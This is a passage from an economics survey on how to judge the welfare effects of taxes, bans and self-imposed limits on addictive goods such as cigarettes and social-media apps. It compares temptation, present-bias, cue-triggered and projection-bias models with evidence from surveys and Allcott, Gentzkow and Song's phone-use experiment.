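| Gul and Pesendorfer | Worse off | Better off |

Odermatt and Stutzer also compared people by how likely they were to smoke. A 50 per cent price rise lowered the life satisfaction of likely smokers by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale. Smoking bans had no clear effect on the satisfaction of smokers as a whole, but raised it by about 0.09 points among the people most likely to have tried and failed to quit in the past year. Higher prices did not help this group and probably made them less satisfied.

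This is the pattern in the bottom row of the table, but the evidence for it is fragile. When Odermatt and Stutzer allowed satisfaction to follow a separate trend in each group, the benefit of bans for failed quitters fell to 0.05 points and was no longer statistically different from zero. They also could not explain why their result for prices contradicts Gruber and Mullainathan's, even after trying very similar methods on the European data. They suggest that smoking may carry more stigma in North America, so people there may gain more from quitting.

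Other studies they describe have mixed results. Brodeur found that higher taxes in the United States affected smokers' life satisfaction no differently from that of non-smokers, while bans in bars and restaurants had a more positive effect on smokers who did not quit. Leicester and Levell found no robust effect of smoking bans on mental well-being in Britain.

The reply about surgery also applies to bans. If a survey after a tax rise can't show that the tax was worth it, a survey after a smoking ban can't show that the ban was worth it either. Gul and Pesendorfer would need other evidence that smokers benefit, such as smokers choosing a ban for themselves.

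### Would smokers vote for a ban?

Many smokers say they support bans. *Majority of Public Support Smokefree Generation* (Action on Smoking and Health [ASH], 2025) reports a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in England, in which 52 per cent of smokers supported a proposal to permanently ban tobacco sales to people below a certain age. ASH campaigns against smoking. The blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2025), which opposes such bans, points out that ASH's report did not give the wording of the question.

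The main problem, more than the wording, is that the ban would not apply to any of the smokers in the survey, who may have been thinking of their children. The same problem arises with smoking in cars. ASH's *Public support for Government action on tobacco in Great Britain* reports that 82 per cent of smokers in 2017 supported the ban on smoking in cars with children, up from 20 per cent in 2010, before it became law. Only 32 per cent supported a ban on smoking in all cars, which would also restrict smokers who drive alone.

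A survey in New Zealand is more informative, because it covered limits on the respondents' own smoking. The government was planning to allow only cigarettes with very little nicotine, close most tobacco shops and ban sales to a whole generation. *Support for and likely impacts of endgame measures in the Smokefree Aotearoa Action Plan* (Nip, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is an analysis of answers from 1,230 people. About four-fifths of them smoked, and the rest had recently quit. Of those with an opinion, 75 per cent supported the nicotine limit, but only 35 per cent supported reducing the number of shops.

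In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, the nicotine limit is a cap on the dose, while closing shops works more like a tax, since it makes cigarettes harder to get but leaves them just as tempting. Their theory predicts that smokers who want commitment will prefer the nicotine limit, as these respondents did. But the comparison is an imperfect test, because nearly a fifth of the respondents had no opinion on the nicotine limit, and few could have tried such cigarettes, which New Zealand shops had never sold. Support was also lower among people who still smoked than among those who had quit.

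### When a ban leaves an illegal market

In the model, a cap makes larger doses impossible to get. A real ban usually leaves an illegal supply at a higher price, which has the same effect on the buyer as a tax without a refund. If the addicted person in the example could still buy the drug illegally for 0.4, a ban would give them 6.7 instead of 10.

How much this matters depends on how many people would use the illegal supply. In the New Zealand survey, 19 per cent of smokers expected to look for other sources if the law limited nicotine, while 46 per cent expected to smoke less, quit or switch to vaping. Suppose a ban on the drug in the example left one addicted person in five with an illegal supply at 0.4. That person would lose 0.3 and the other four would gain 3 each. The ban would still do more good than harm by this measure, but the calculation leaves out prison, violence and the risk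 of contaminated drugs. People may also be wrong about what they would do. The survey's predictions were never tested, because a new government repealed all three measures in 2024 before any took effect.

A generational ban spares existing users the pain of being forced to stop. It helps people who have never started, who gain 2 in the example, but does nothing for addicted people who would have welcomed a ban that covered them. Britain adopted a generational ban in 2026, according to GB News' *Killjoy Britain*. It covers people born from 2009 onwards, the oldest of whom turn 18 in 2027, so it has not yet prevented any cigarette purchases that would otherwise have been legal.

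## What changes if people misjudge their habits or act by mistake?

The people in Gul and Pesendorfer's model foresee every temptation and relapse. Real smokers seem to be worse at this. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) cites US government figures on high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent of whom said they would not be smoking five years later. Only 31 per cent of them had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue.

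People who misjudge their future this badly may start a habit they would have refused if they had predicted correctly. Their choices are then weaker evidence of what is good for them, and a tax or a ban might help them, although it could only hurt the planners in Becker and Murphy's model.

### The cost to a later self

A person with present bias multiplies all future utility by a factor β, on top of ordinary discounting. O’Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, combine this with a simple habit, in which a person is either hooked or not, depending on what they did last period. In one of their examples, δ is 0.9 and β is 0.5. Suppose each period is a year and a student spends the first year among friends who smoke:

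| | Utility if she smokes | Utility if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Student year, no habit | 8 | 0 |
| Later year, not hooked | 1 | 0 |
| Later year, hooked | −2 | −12 |

If she smokes as a student and then quits, she gains 8 now and loses 12 next year, which is equivalent to losing 10.8 today. Without present bias, she would not smoke. With β at 0.5, she counts only half of the 10.8, so she compares 8 with 5.4 and smokes. The other 5.4 is the internality, the part of the cost to her later self that she ignores.

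A tax equivalent to 5.4 units of utility would exactly offset it. She would then smoke for a year only if it was worth more than 10.8 units to her, as she would have wanted in advance. In this example, any tax above 2.6 units would stop her.

Without a tax, she smokes and intends to quit the following year. But when that year comes, quitting gives her −12, while smoking for one more year and then quitting gives −2 − 5.4 = −7.4, so she puts it off. She faces the same comparison every year and never quits. By her long-run preferences, which leave out β, the whole habit is worth −10. A tax could still make her quit later, but it would have to exceed 4.6.

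A refunded tax can help the student, although Gul and Pesendorfer found that it could not help an addict who could still afford a full dose. In their model, the strongest temptation on a menu has the same effect on utility whatever the person picks, so their choice from the menu is already the best one for them. The student chooses as if later years counted half as much, but they count fully when she lives through them. Once she is hooked, a refunded tax that made her quit would raise the value of her remaining life from −20 to −12.

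### A dollar more per pack

Gruber and Köszegi used the same idea to estimate a tax on cigarettes. They added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and assumed that smokers know about their bias. The government returns the revenue to smokers and tries to maximise their long-run utility. The best tax per pack is then

tax = (1 − β)H × [1 − k(1 + λ)] / [1 − k(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

H is the total future harm from smoking one more pack, and the smoker ignores (1 − β)H of it. k is δ times the share of the habit stock that survives each month, and λ is the increase in smoking caused by one more unit of stock. The fraction is below 1 because smokers who know about their bias already smoke a little less, to make smoking less attractive to their later selves.

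To estimate H, Gruber and Köszegi considered only early death. They valued a year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110 and assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early. This comes to about $605,000 per smoker, or $30.45 a pack, which implies that each person smokes roughly 20,000 packs.

They set β at 0.9 and δ at 1 for periods of a month, so smokers ignore a tenth of the harm, or $3.05 a pack. If 40 per cent of the habit survives each month and λ is 0.7, the best tax is 0.56 of that amount, or $1.70. Across the values they considered, the best tax ranged from $0.33 to $2.89. They ruled out the lowest figure because it implies that smoking adjusts to a tax rise much more slowly than it did in their data. They concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar, on top of any tax for the harm that smokers do to others. The average US cigarette tax at the time was 65 cents.

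The estimate omits illness and other harms short of death, and including them would raise it. It is also very sensitive to β, which Gruber and Köszegi took from psychological evidence on impatience because they couldn't estimate it from smoking data. With β at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the estimate would fall from $1.70 to 83 cents.

Gruber and Köszegi's evidence that people smoke less before an expected price rise came from US birth certificates, which record whether the mother smoked. They looked at the months between a state's passing a tax rise and its taking effect. The result fits both present bias and consistent planning. The two theories differ on how strongly people should react to a rise one month away compared with one two months away, but the estimate for all waiting periods together was only 2.3 times its standard error, so Gruber and Köszegi couldn't break it down by length of wait.

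Better evidence for present bias comes from how people try to quit. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. A consistent planner would have no reason to do this or to bet on quitting.

*Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* points out that smokers would not need a tax if they could reliably commit themselves not to smoke. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that a market would provide a reliable way to do this, because if one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote.

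### Does it help to know your own weakness?

The student in the example is naive, because she expects to quit and never does. A sophisticated student with the same tastes would know that she would never quit if she started. She would compare the gain of 8 with a lifetime of smoking from next year on, which has a value of −20 next year and which she counts today as a loss of 9. Because the loss is larger than the gain, she would not start.

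Knowing about one's own bias can also make a person worse off. Suppose smoking is worth the same every year, 1.7 to someone who is not hooked and −1.3 to someone who is. The naive person expects to quit after a year, weighs the 1.7 from smoking now against a later cost she counts as 5.4, and abstains. The sophisticated person may think that she will smoke next year whatever she does now. Abstaining today would then gain her only 3 next year, the difference between smoking unhooked and smoking hooked. She counts this future gain as 1.35, which is less than the 1.7 from smoking now, so she smokes and continues for life.

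| Appeal of smoking | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the first year, then 1 | Never smokes | Smokes for life (−10) | Never smokes |
| 1.7 every year | Never smokes | Never smokes | Smokes for life (−10) |

O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the top row more realistic, because cigarettes and drugs usually appeal more to young people than to older people. If people would eventually lose interest in the drug, addiction no longer seems inevitable, and a sophisticated person, who knows about their bias, has a reason to abstain. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that self-control problems are a plausible cause of severe harm only when people are also partly unaware of them. However, they rely on examples for sophisticated people whose tastes change with age, because they found no general result about how large the harm could be.

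They do have a general result for a habit that starts with a temporary shock, such as a divorce, after which the drug has no appeal to someone who isn't hooked. Suppose the shock makes abstaining painful for one year, the habit also lasts a year, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. A consistent planner can lose at most the pain of abstaining during the year of the shock. A sophisticated person can lose up to twice as much, and a naive person up to 11 times as much. The naive person's loss comes mainly from putting off quitting after the shock is over.

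Responses to cigarette prices provide some evidence that smokers are naive. For a consistent planner with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a permanent price rise should matter 20 times as much as a rise that lasts one year. For a smoker who always expects to quit soon, the two should matter about equally, because this smoker doesn't expect to pay the later prices. In Becker and colleagues' estimates, the permanent rise had only 1.17 to 1.35 times the effect of the temporary one. Consistent planners would respond this way only if they discounted the future at 56 to 223 per cent a year.

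O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that their calculation is crude, since people in their model either smoke or don't. Smokers may also have ignored next year's price simply because they did not know it. Gruber and Köszegi found that states had passed only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year in advance.

### One cigarette and the rule is broken

The sophisticated person in the bottom row smokes because she believes she will smoke next year anyway. Suppose she believes instead that she will never smoke if she abstains now, but that a single year of smoking would lead to a lifetime of it. Smoking now would then replace a future worth 0 with one worth −13. She counts this as a loss of 5.85, which is more than the 1.7 she would gain, so she abstains.

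This belief is as accurate as the first one. If she got hooked, she would then value smoking for life at −7.15 and quitting at −12, so she would prefer to keep smoking. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this outcome because they consider only behaviour that could also arise in a long but finite life. A person who is sure to smoke in her last year has no reason to abstain in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the rule fails.

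*Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong 2025) studies such rules in a model where people can consume any amount and the habit builds up gradually. Under a bright-line rule, people keep their consumption low while their habit stock is below a threshold. If they cross it, their consumption climbs to a much higher level and stays there. Dong proves that people with present bias cannot avoid excessive use without such a rule. They can always sustain one if their past use is low, but not if it is heavy.

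These rules explain why one drink can end months of sobriety. The drink adds almost nothing to the habit, but the drinker no longer believes that they will stay sober, so they have little reason to hold back. In Becker and Murphy's theory, by contrast, someone for whom abstinence is best would almost always return to it after a small lapse.

A rule of strict abstinence is also more robust than one that allows moderate use, because an unexpected shock can push a moderate user past the rule's limit. Dong suggests this may be why more than 90 per cent of US addiction treatment programmes aim for abstinence. The programmes may also have medical reasons. The model does not explain how someone who has no rule comes to believe in one.

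Gruber and Köszegi's tax formula leaves out bright-line rules because it assumes smoking changes smoothly with the habit stock. A tax would have less to correct for someone whose rule works.

### Cues and cravings

Present bias applies all the time, but many ex-smokers are comfortable for weeks and then crave a cigarette when someone pours coffee. David Laibson modeled this in 2001. As Bose and Makris describe his model, cues such as coffee appear at random, and the more a person has smoked around a cue, the more it makes them want to smoke.

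Suppose the utility figures for Becker and Murphy's lifelong smoker apply only when coffee is on the table. With coffee, smoking gives −1 and not smoking gives −9. Without coffee, smoking gives 1 and not smoking gives 0. The smoker would give up to 2 units of utility to avoid the coffee, but once the coffee is there, hiding the cigarettes would lower utility by 8 units. Laibson's smoker therefore wants to avoid cravings but does not want to commit to not smoking during one. This smoker would gain from fewer cues, for instance if a café stopped putting out ashtrays, but not from a tax or a ban on cigarettes.

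In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) go further and treat much of addicts' drug use as a mistake. In their model, a person is normally in a cold state and chooses according to their preferences. A cue can put them into a hot state, in which they take the drug whether or not they want to. Past use makes a person more sensitive to cues. Knowing this, a person in the cold state can choose a way of life that limits their exposure, for example by joining Alcoholics Anonymous or entering rehabilitation.

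The argument relies on neuroscience. As the blog post *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015) summarises it, addictive substances interfere with the brain's forecasts of near-future pleasure, so wanting a drug is different from liking it.

Suppose a drinker gets 3 more units of utility from an evening at a bar than from an evening at home. A drink in the hot state lowers his utility by 5 units, including the effect of its price. He enters the hot state on half of his evenings at the bar and a tenth of his evenings at home.

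| Policy | Average value of going to the bar | Average value of staying home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax of 1 per drink | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Tax of 3 per drink | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| No alcohol available | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The lower tax takes his money without changing his behavior, because he ignores the price in the hot state. The higher tax reduces his drinking, since he now stays home, but it makes him worse off. Even with a refund, he would get −0.5, compared with 0.5 before the tax. He had already accurately weighed the risk of going out, so the tax corrects no error.

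Removing the alcohol helps him most, but the model allows for people who also drink deliberately in the cold state, and a ban would hurt them. Measures that reduce cues, such as limits on advertising, would prevent mistakes without taking anything from deliberate drinkers. Keeping alcohol out of reach only for those who ask would do the same. Subsidised treatment also works as insurance, because running into the wrong cue is partly a matter of luck.

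Bernheim and Rangel argue that their model provides a clear welfare standard, because a person's true preferences never change and we can infer them from choices in the cold state. But it is hard to tell which state someone is in. As Bose and Makris observe, a person who takes a drug by mistake behaves much like someone who takes it because abstaining would be unbearable. A ban would protect the first person but make the second suffer, and we could not tell them apart by what they consumed. The case for calling drug use a mistake therefore depends on evidence about the brain or on what people say afterwards.

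### Predicting tomorrow's tastes from today's

Someone who shops for food when hungry tends to buy too much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to be closer to present ones than they will be. In a habit model, people with this bias predict their future tastes partly from their present habit stock, when they should use only their future one.

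The earlier smoking example, with a yearly utility of c(1 + 7h) − 9h, shows how projection bias can start a habit. For someone with no habit, a lifetime of smoking is worth −6.4. If cigarettes never changed their tastes, it would be worth 10. A person with projection bias takes a weighted average of the two, and will start smoking if the weight on present tastes is more than 39 per cent, even if they are patient and have enough willpower.

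The same bias makes quitting harder. At a habit stock of 0.4, the best plan is to quit, which is worth −6.5, compared with −7.8 for smoking for life. But a smoker who expects the present craving to last forever thinks quitting would mean −3.6 every year, and so keeps smoking. Before a habit forms, people with this bias underestimate the hold it will have on them, and afterwards they underestimate how much it would fade if they quit.

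A commitment would help people who misjudge their habits, but they have no reason to buy one because they don't expect to be wrong. A tax can help them, as it can people with naive present bias, because it makes up for a harm they don't take into account.

Bose and Makris's consumer, who is unsure whether smoking causes cravings, can also be wrong about the future, but makes no error of reasoning. In the earlier example, the consumer gave in to a craving if they thought the chance that smoking causes cravings was below 56 per cent. Each craving is evidence that it does. Suppose the consumer starts with an estimate of 20 per cent, and that a craving comes in 60 per cent of weeks if smoking causes them and 20 per cent if it doesn't. One craving raises the estimate to 43 per cent, and a second raises it to 69 per cent. If the same threshold applies each week, the consumer gives in to the first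 craving and resists the second.

Occasional smoking and failed attempts to quit can thus be ways of learning how risky smoking is. The model also implies that if a drug is more addictive, beginners may use it more and experienced users, who have learned how risky another dose is, may use it less. People can also learn from the experience of friends who smoke.

The consumer would pay to avoid a craving, but would not pay to have cigarettes out of reach during one. Bose and Makris therefore recommend campaigns that inform people how addictive a substance is. They see Allen Carr's book *The Easy Way to Stop Smoking* as a practical version of this. In it, Carr tells smokers that the benefits they feel are only relief from subtle cravings. Either Bose or Makris quit smoking with the book's help.

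### Paying people to use their phones less

The same person could make several of these errors. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to measure them separately in *Digital Addiction* (2021), an NBER working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2022. They recruited American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study between March and July 2020. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average at the start was 153 minutes a day.

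The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They announced the payments three weeks in advance to see whether people would prepare for them.

| Three-week period | Change in daily use compared with people not offered the money |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payments | −5 minutes |
| During payments | −56 minutes (39 per cent) |
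| First period after payments | −19 minutes |
| Second period after payments | −12 minutes |

The lasting reduction suggests a habit, as it did in the gym experiments. A person who knew this and acted on it would have cut down before the payments began, because a weaker habit would have made the paid reduction easier. Most of the 5-minute reduction does not look like such preparation, because it came soon after the announcement and then faded, whereas preparation should increase as the payments approach. In the second half of the waiting period, people used their phones only 2 minutes less. According to the model, fully attentive people would have cut their use by 16 minutes, so participants responded only 12 per cent as much.

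Yet when the researchers asked participants to predict their phone use after the payments ended, the predictions were about right. Participants seem to have known about the habit but ignored it when deciding how long to spend on their phones. This makes projection bias harder to fix than a false belief, since telling people about the habit would not teach them anything. In the Indian handwashing experiment, by contrast, households did begin to build the habit early.

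### Limits that people set for themselves

In the same study, a random 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day. When people reached a limit, most could extend it, either immediately or after a delay of up to 20 minutes, but some could not extend it at all.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to affect their use in the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting feature reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, although about half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, whereas a consumer who planned as Becker and Murphy assume would have no use for it.

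Participants were only slightly naive. Those who had neither the payment nor the limits used the six apps for 6 more minutes a day than they had predicted, an error of 4 per cent. Allcott and colleagues estimate from this that people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter.

They then calculated how much people would use these apps if they had no self-control problems. They assumed that the limits, which reduced use by 24 minutes in the first three weeks, removed all temptation. The reduction grows over time, because using the phone less this month lowers the habit stock next month, which reduces use further. The rate at which the effect of the payments faded implies that the reduction eventually doubles to 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of the original 153. A tax of $1.09 an hour would have the same effect.

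Unlike the measured 16 per cent, the 31 per cent figure depends on the model, and limits alone never produced a 48-minute reduction in the experiment. The model implies that the limits' effect should have grown over time as the habit weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If the limits removed only part of the temptation, however, the true share would be higher than 31 per cent.

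The estimate could be too high or too low. Fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw the advertisements clicked on them, and those who joined did so early in the pandemic, when most of them had more free time. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

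Each person loses little welfare from overuse, about $4.62 over three weeks, because many of the extra minutes are worth almost as much to people as whatever else they would do. This figure leaves out any direct effect of the habit stock on well-being, which Allcott and colleagues could not estimate from choices. Gul and Pesendorfer found the same obstacle in Becker and Murphy's theory.

### Research since the experiment

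*Digital addiction*, a follow-up policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the total loss from overuse in the United States at about $20 billion a year and stresses that it falls unevenly. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. This variation is an argument for letting people choose their own limits rather than setting a single rule for everyone.

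Newer experiments have found that staying off social media makes people only a little happier. Allcott and others reported in 2025 that an extra five weeks away from Facebook or Instagram raised an index of emotional well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. In the original experiment, the payments raised a similar index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better.

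Bursztyn and others (2025) raise a different problem. They found that social media benefits its users when everyone else's use is held fixed, but lowers total welfare once the harm to people who stay off it is counted. Some users would prefer that a platform did not exist but stay on it because they don't want to miss out. Such a person might refuse a limit on their own use and still vote for a limit on everyone's. Their willingness to pay for a personal limit would then be a poor measure of whether they wanted less social media overall.

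Allcott and colleagues are also working with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer to study the delays in their original experiment. If a craving passes quickly, a two-minute wait before extending a limit may be enough for a person to decide calmly, and they could still use the app when they really needed it. Most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately. A delay would help both a drinker in Bernheim and Rangel's hot state and someone with present bias, so its success would not show which explanation was right.

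The brief doubts that such tools would help teenagers much, who may not yet have settled preferences about how much social media is good for them. It also distinguishes harmful features from improvements, a distinction courts may need. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Courts cannot tell from time spent on an app whether a feature is harmful, because people also spend more time on an app when it gets better. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose in advance to have the feature, which is close to Gul and Pesendorfer's test for temptation.

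### Telling the accounts apart

In the phone experiment, people paid for limits, which is hard to reconcile with pure rational addiction, and underestimated their use, which is hard to reconcile with full self-knowledge. The experiment cannot distinguish present bias from temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense. That would require finding people who would pay to block an app but would not open it if it stayed available. The researchers acknowledge that cues could also have produced the lasting effect of the payments.

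The table compares the accounts for a harmful habit, leaving aside harm to other people. It assumes that the government refunds the tax and that a ban leaves no illegal supply.

| Account | Value of commitment | Effect of a tax | Effect of a ban | Data that could separate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | None | Hurts or does nothing | Hurts | People cut down before price rises but refuse even free commitments |
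| Temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer) | Positive, even for people who would resist | Cannot help if a full dose stays affordable | Helps those who would commit to abstaining | People pay to remove an option that they would not have taken |
| Present bias, sophisticated | Positive if it changes behaviour | Can help | Helps if abstaining is best in the long run | People predict their use correctly and pay only for limits that change it |
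| Present bias, naive | None in their own eyes | Can help, often more than if they were sophisticated | Helps if abstaining is best in the long run | People keep underestimating their future use |
| Cue-triggered cravings (Laibson) | Positive for avoiding cues, none for removing the drug | Hurts or does nothing | Hurts | Use follows cues but still responds to prices during a craving |
| Cue-triggered mistakes (Bernheim and Rangel) | Positive for avoiding cues or the drug | Does not stop use in the hot state | Prevents mistakes but hurts deliberate users | Use in the hot state ignores prices, and brain evidence separates wanting from liking |
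| Projection bias | None in their own eyes | Can help | Can help by preventing a habit or ending one | People ignore announced price changes and mispredict their tastes |
| Unknown addictiveness (Bose and Makris) | Positive for avoiding cravings, none for removing the drug | Can help only if people underestimate the risk | Can help only if people underestimate the risk | News about addictiveness changes use, while familiar health warnings don't |

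## Can welfare still be read from choices when tastes change?

Economists usually judge whether a ban or a tax helps a smoker by what she chooses, but a habit can make her choose differently on different days. Suppose that on Monday she would lock away Tuesday's cigarettes if she could, but on Tuesday, with the cigarettes in reach, she smokes. Her choices on the two days conflict, so it is unclear whether locking the cigarettes away would make her better off.

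For example, smoking on Tuesday gives her 6 units of utility that day and causes 10 units of harm on Wednesday. She has present bias with β = 0.5 and no other discounting, so she counts utility on any later day at half its value. On Tuesday she weighs 6 against 5 and smokes. On Monday both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she weighs 3 against 5 and would rather lock the cigarettes away.

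### One ranking of menus

Gul and Pesendorfer deny that these choices conflict. With the lock, she faces the menu {abstain} on Tuesday, and without it she faces {abstain, smoke}. Her choice on Monday shows that she is better off with the first menu, and her choice on Tuesday shows that, if she is able to smoke, she is better off smoking than struggling not to. Both can be true of a person whose ranking of menus never changes.

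Suppose smoking has a commitment utility of −4 in their formula, the pleasure minus the harm, and a temptation utility of 5. Without the lock, giving in is worth −4 and resisting is worth −5, so she smokes. With the lock she gets 0, which makes her better off by 4, and we can conclude this without overruling her. A government can help people like her by supplying commitment they want, but Gul and Pesendorfer leave no room for helping people against their wishes.

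Whether she should accept the lock depends on when she decides. Suppose she is first offered it on Tuesday, when the packet is already on the table. Accepting it then means giving up a cigarette she could have had, which is as hard as abstaining, so accepting is worth −5. She would refuse, and by Gul and Pesendorfer's criterion she would be right to. In their 2002 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same reasoning to a tax, which might benefit a person who adopts it before temptation begins but harm the same person if the decision comes later.

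### The friend and the mast

Gul and Pesendorfer support their view with a story. A smoker decides to quit and throws out her last packet. The next day she visits a friend, who offers her a cigarette, and she accepts it. Afterwards the friend's spouse complains that the friend knew the smoker was trying to quit. The friend replies that yesterday's self wanted to quit, but today's self accepted the cigarette and was nice enough to visit.

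Gul and Pesendorfer think this is a bad excuse, though it might be adequate if each day's self were a separate person. In their account, the offer harmed the smoker, and her acceptance shows only that refusing would have been too hard.

A referee pointed out that someone who believes in separate selves could also blame the friend for harming the later self who will suffer the damage. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that the offer would then be just as objectionable if the smoker had never thrown the packet away, whereas they object to it because she had tried to commit. But her effort can only be evidence of what she wanted. By their own formula, a smoker who wanted to quit but never threw her cigarettes away would lose just as much from the offer. The story may also appeal to us because we think friends should respect each other's decisions, a reason unrelated to welfare.

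Another objection from a referee concerns Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he heard the song, he shouted at the crew to untie him, and at that moment he was presumably less happy than he would have been untied. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that welfare has little to do with happiness at any one moment. A patient's pain from surgery, for example, doesn't show whether the operation was worthwhile.

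They are right about single moments, but Odysseus fits their formula badly. In the formula, an option a person has removed no longer tempts them, so Odysseus should feel no pull from the song once he is tied to the mast. One could instead treat his misery as part of what he chose, and give "tied up and listening" a lower commitment utility. His choice is then a good guide to his welfare only if he knew beforehand how miserable he would be.

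Happiness can still be relevant to welfare despite the surgery example. *Utility and Happiness* divides happiness into a short-run part, which responds to recent news about a person's lifetime utility, and a baseline mood, which people value alongside goods such as health and entertainment. On this theory, a smoker's gloom in front of a locked cupboard could be a real loss, though her welfare also depends on other things. If the lock surprised her, the drop in her mood would also be some evidence about her preferences.

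### Welfare as another word for choice

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), Gul and Pesendorfer defend the general approach against economists who hoped to use psychology and neuroscience to find a person's "true utility", which might differ from the utility that explains the person's choices. According to Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer accept that such research could be useful in economics. They object to replacing choice with some other measure of what is good for people. The title of their 2007 article, *Welfare without Happiness*, describes this position well.

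On this approach, saying that the lock makes the smoker better off means that she would choose it if she could. The claim is therefore testable, because if a model implies that a policy would help her and she turns it down, the model is wrong. An economist with an independent standard of welfare can't be refuted this way, since he can always blame her refusal on bad judgement.

Critics such as Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone cannot establish which situations make people better off, even if people are perfectly rational. Suppose a woman feels proud of locking her own cupboard but would feel humiliated if her landlord locked it without asking. We cannot learn the value to her of the landlord's lock by letting her choose it, because the landlord would then no longer be imposing it on her.

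*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general procedure for observing choice can reveal. The restaurant habit seems to be an example, since two formulas implied the same choices between plans but different amounts of harm to the person from a lavish past.

Economists who want to keep choice as the standard can argue that the alternatives are worse. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) discusses the difficulties of measuring well-being and makes a case for defining welfare directly by choice. Anyone may define welfare this way, but then a smoker who asks whether the lock would be good for her learns only that she would choose it, which she already knew. To advise her, we need some reason to trust what she wanted on Monday.

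### Why trust Monday?

Gul and Pesendorfer's model gives no special weight to what the woman wants on Monday. Each day, she should want the same thing for the next day. If on Monday she wants to lock away Tuesday's cigarettes, then on Tuesday, even while smoking, she should want to lock away Wednesday's. If she does, her wish on Monday was not a passing mood. If smoking on Tuesday instead makes her want cigarettes for Wednesday, she violates Assumption P, and the model no longer provides a single standard for judging both days.

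Even a stable wish can be based on a mistake. Suppose she wrongly expects to resist on Tuesday without effort, so she turns down a lock. An economist who equated welfare with choice would conclude that the lock could not help her. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge in a footnote that their criterion would make no sense for people who mispredict their own behaviour. This exception is large, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that people in the phone experiment underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

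She could also be wrong to want the lock. Perhaps she has just smoked when she decides on Monday, and has forgotten what a craving feels like. If the cigarette would bring relief worth 12 on Tuesday, instead of the 6 she expects, the relief outweighs the harm of 10, and locking the cigarette away makes her worse off by 2.

Experience can reduce both kinds of error. Most participants in the phone experiment still had effective limits after several weeks, which suggests that they hadn't badly misjudged what the limits would be like. There is no such evidence for a commitment that a person makes only once, such as a permanent ban.

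The smoker cannot settle the matter by choosing which of her choices should count, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. She would have to decide by Monday, because Tuesday evening would be too late. That decision would be another choice made in advance, and the dispute is about whether to trust such choices. Her choices are compatible both with the view that deciding in advance protects her from lapses of self-control and with the view that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and over-intellectualise it beforehand.

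### Setting β to 1

Economists who study present bias often use a long-run criterion. They keep β in the model to predict what a person will do, then set β to 1 to judge whether the choice was good for them. For the smoker, this gives 6 − 10 = −4, so the lock helps. O'Donoghue and Rabin used this criterion for the student who never quits, and Gruber and Köszegi used it to calculate their cigarette tax.

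The criterion assumes that the extra weight she puts on today is a defect, while her ordinary discounting, δ, is a legitimate part of her tastes. This assumption lets an economist conclude that the lock would help her even if she is naive and sees no need for it.

One argument for the criterion is that a smoker's preference on Tuesday is in the minority. On every earlier day she would rather not smoke on Tuesday, and she changes her mind only on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that we can count in this way. Many smokers decide about a cigarette only when they want one, so the result may be reversed if we count the occasions on which people actually decide instead of the days on which they could. A minority preference may also be the best informed.

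Gul and Pesendorfer complain that the long-run criterion separates welfare from choice. Under it, a tax could be good for smokers even if they would all vote against it, because the tax serves the preferences of an earlier self who is "long dead". They also object that the criterion gives the lock the same value whether she considers it on Monday or Tuesday. These complaints are unlikely to persuade supporters of the criterion, who expect a person with present bias to oppose the lock on Tuesday and think we should ignore that opposition.

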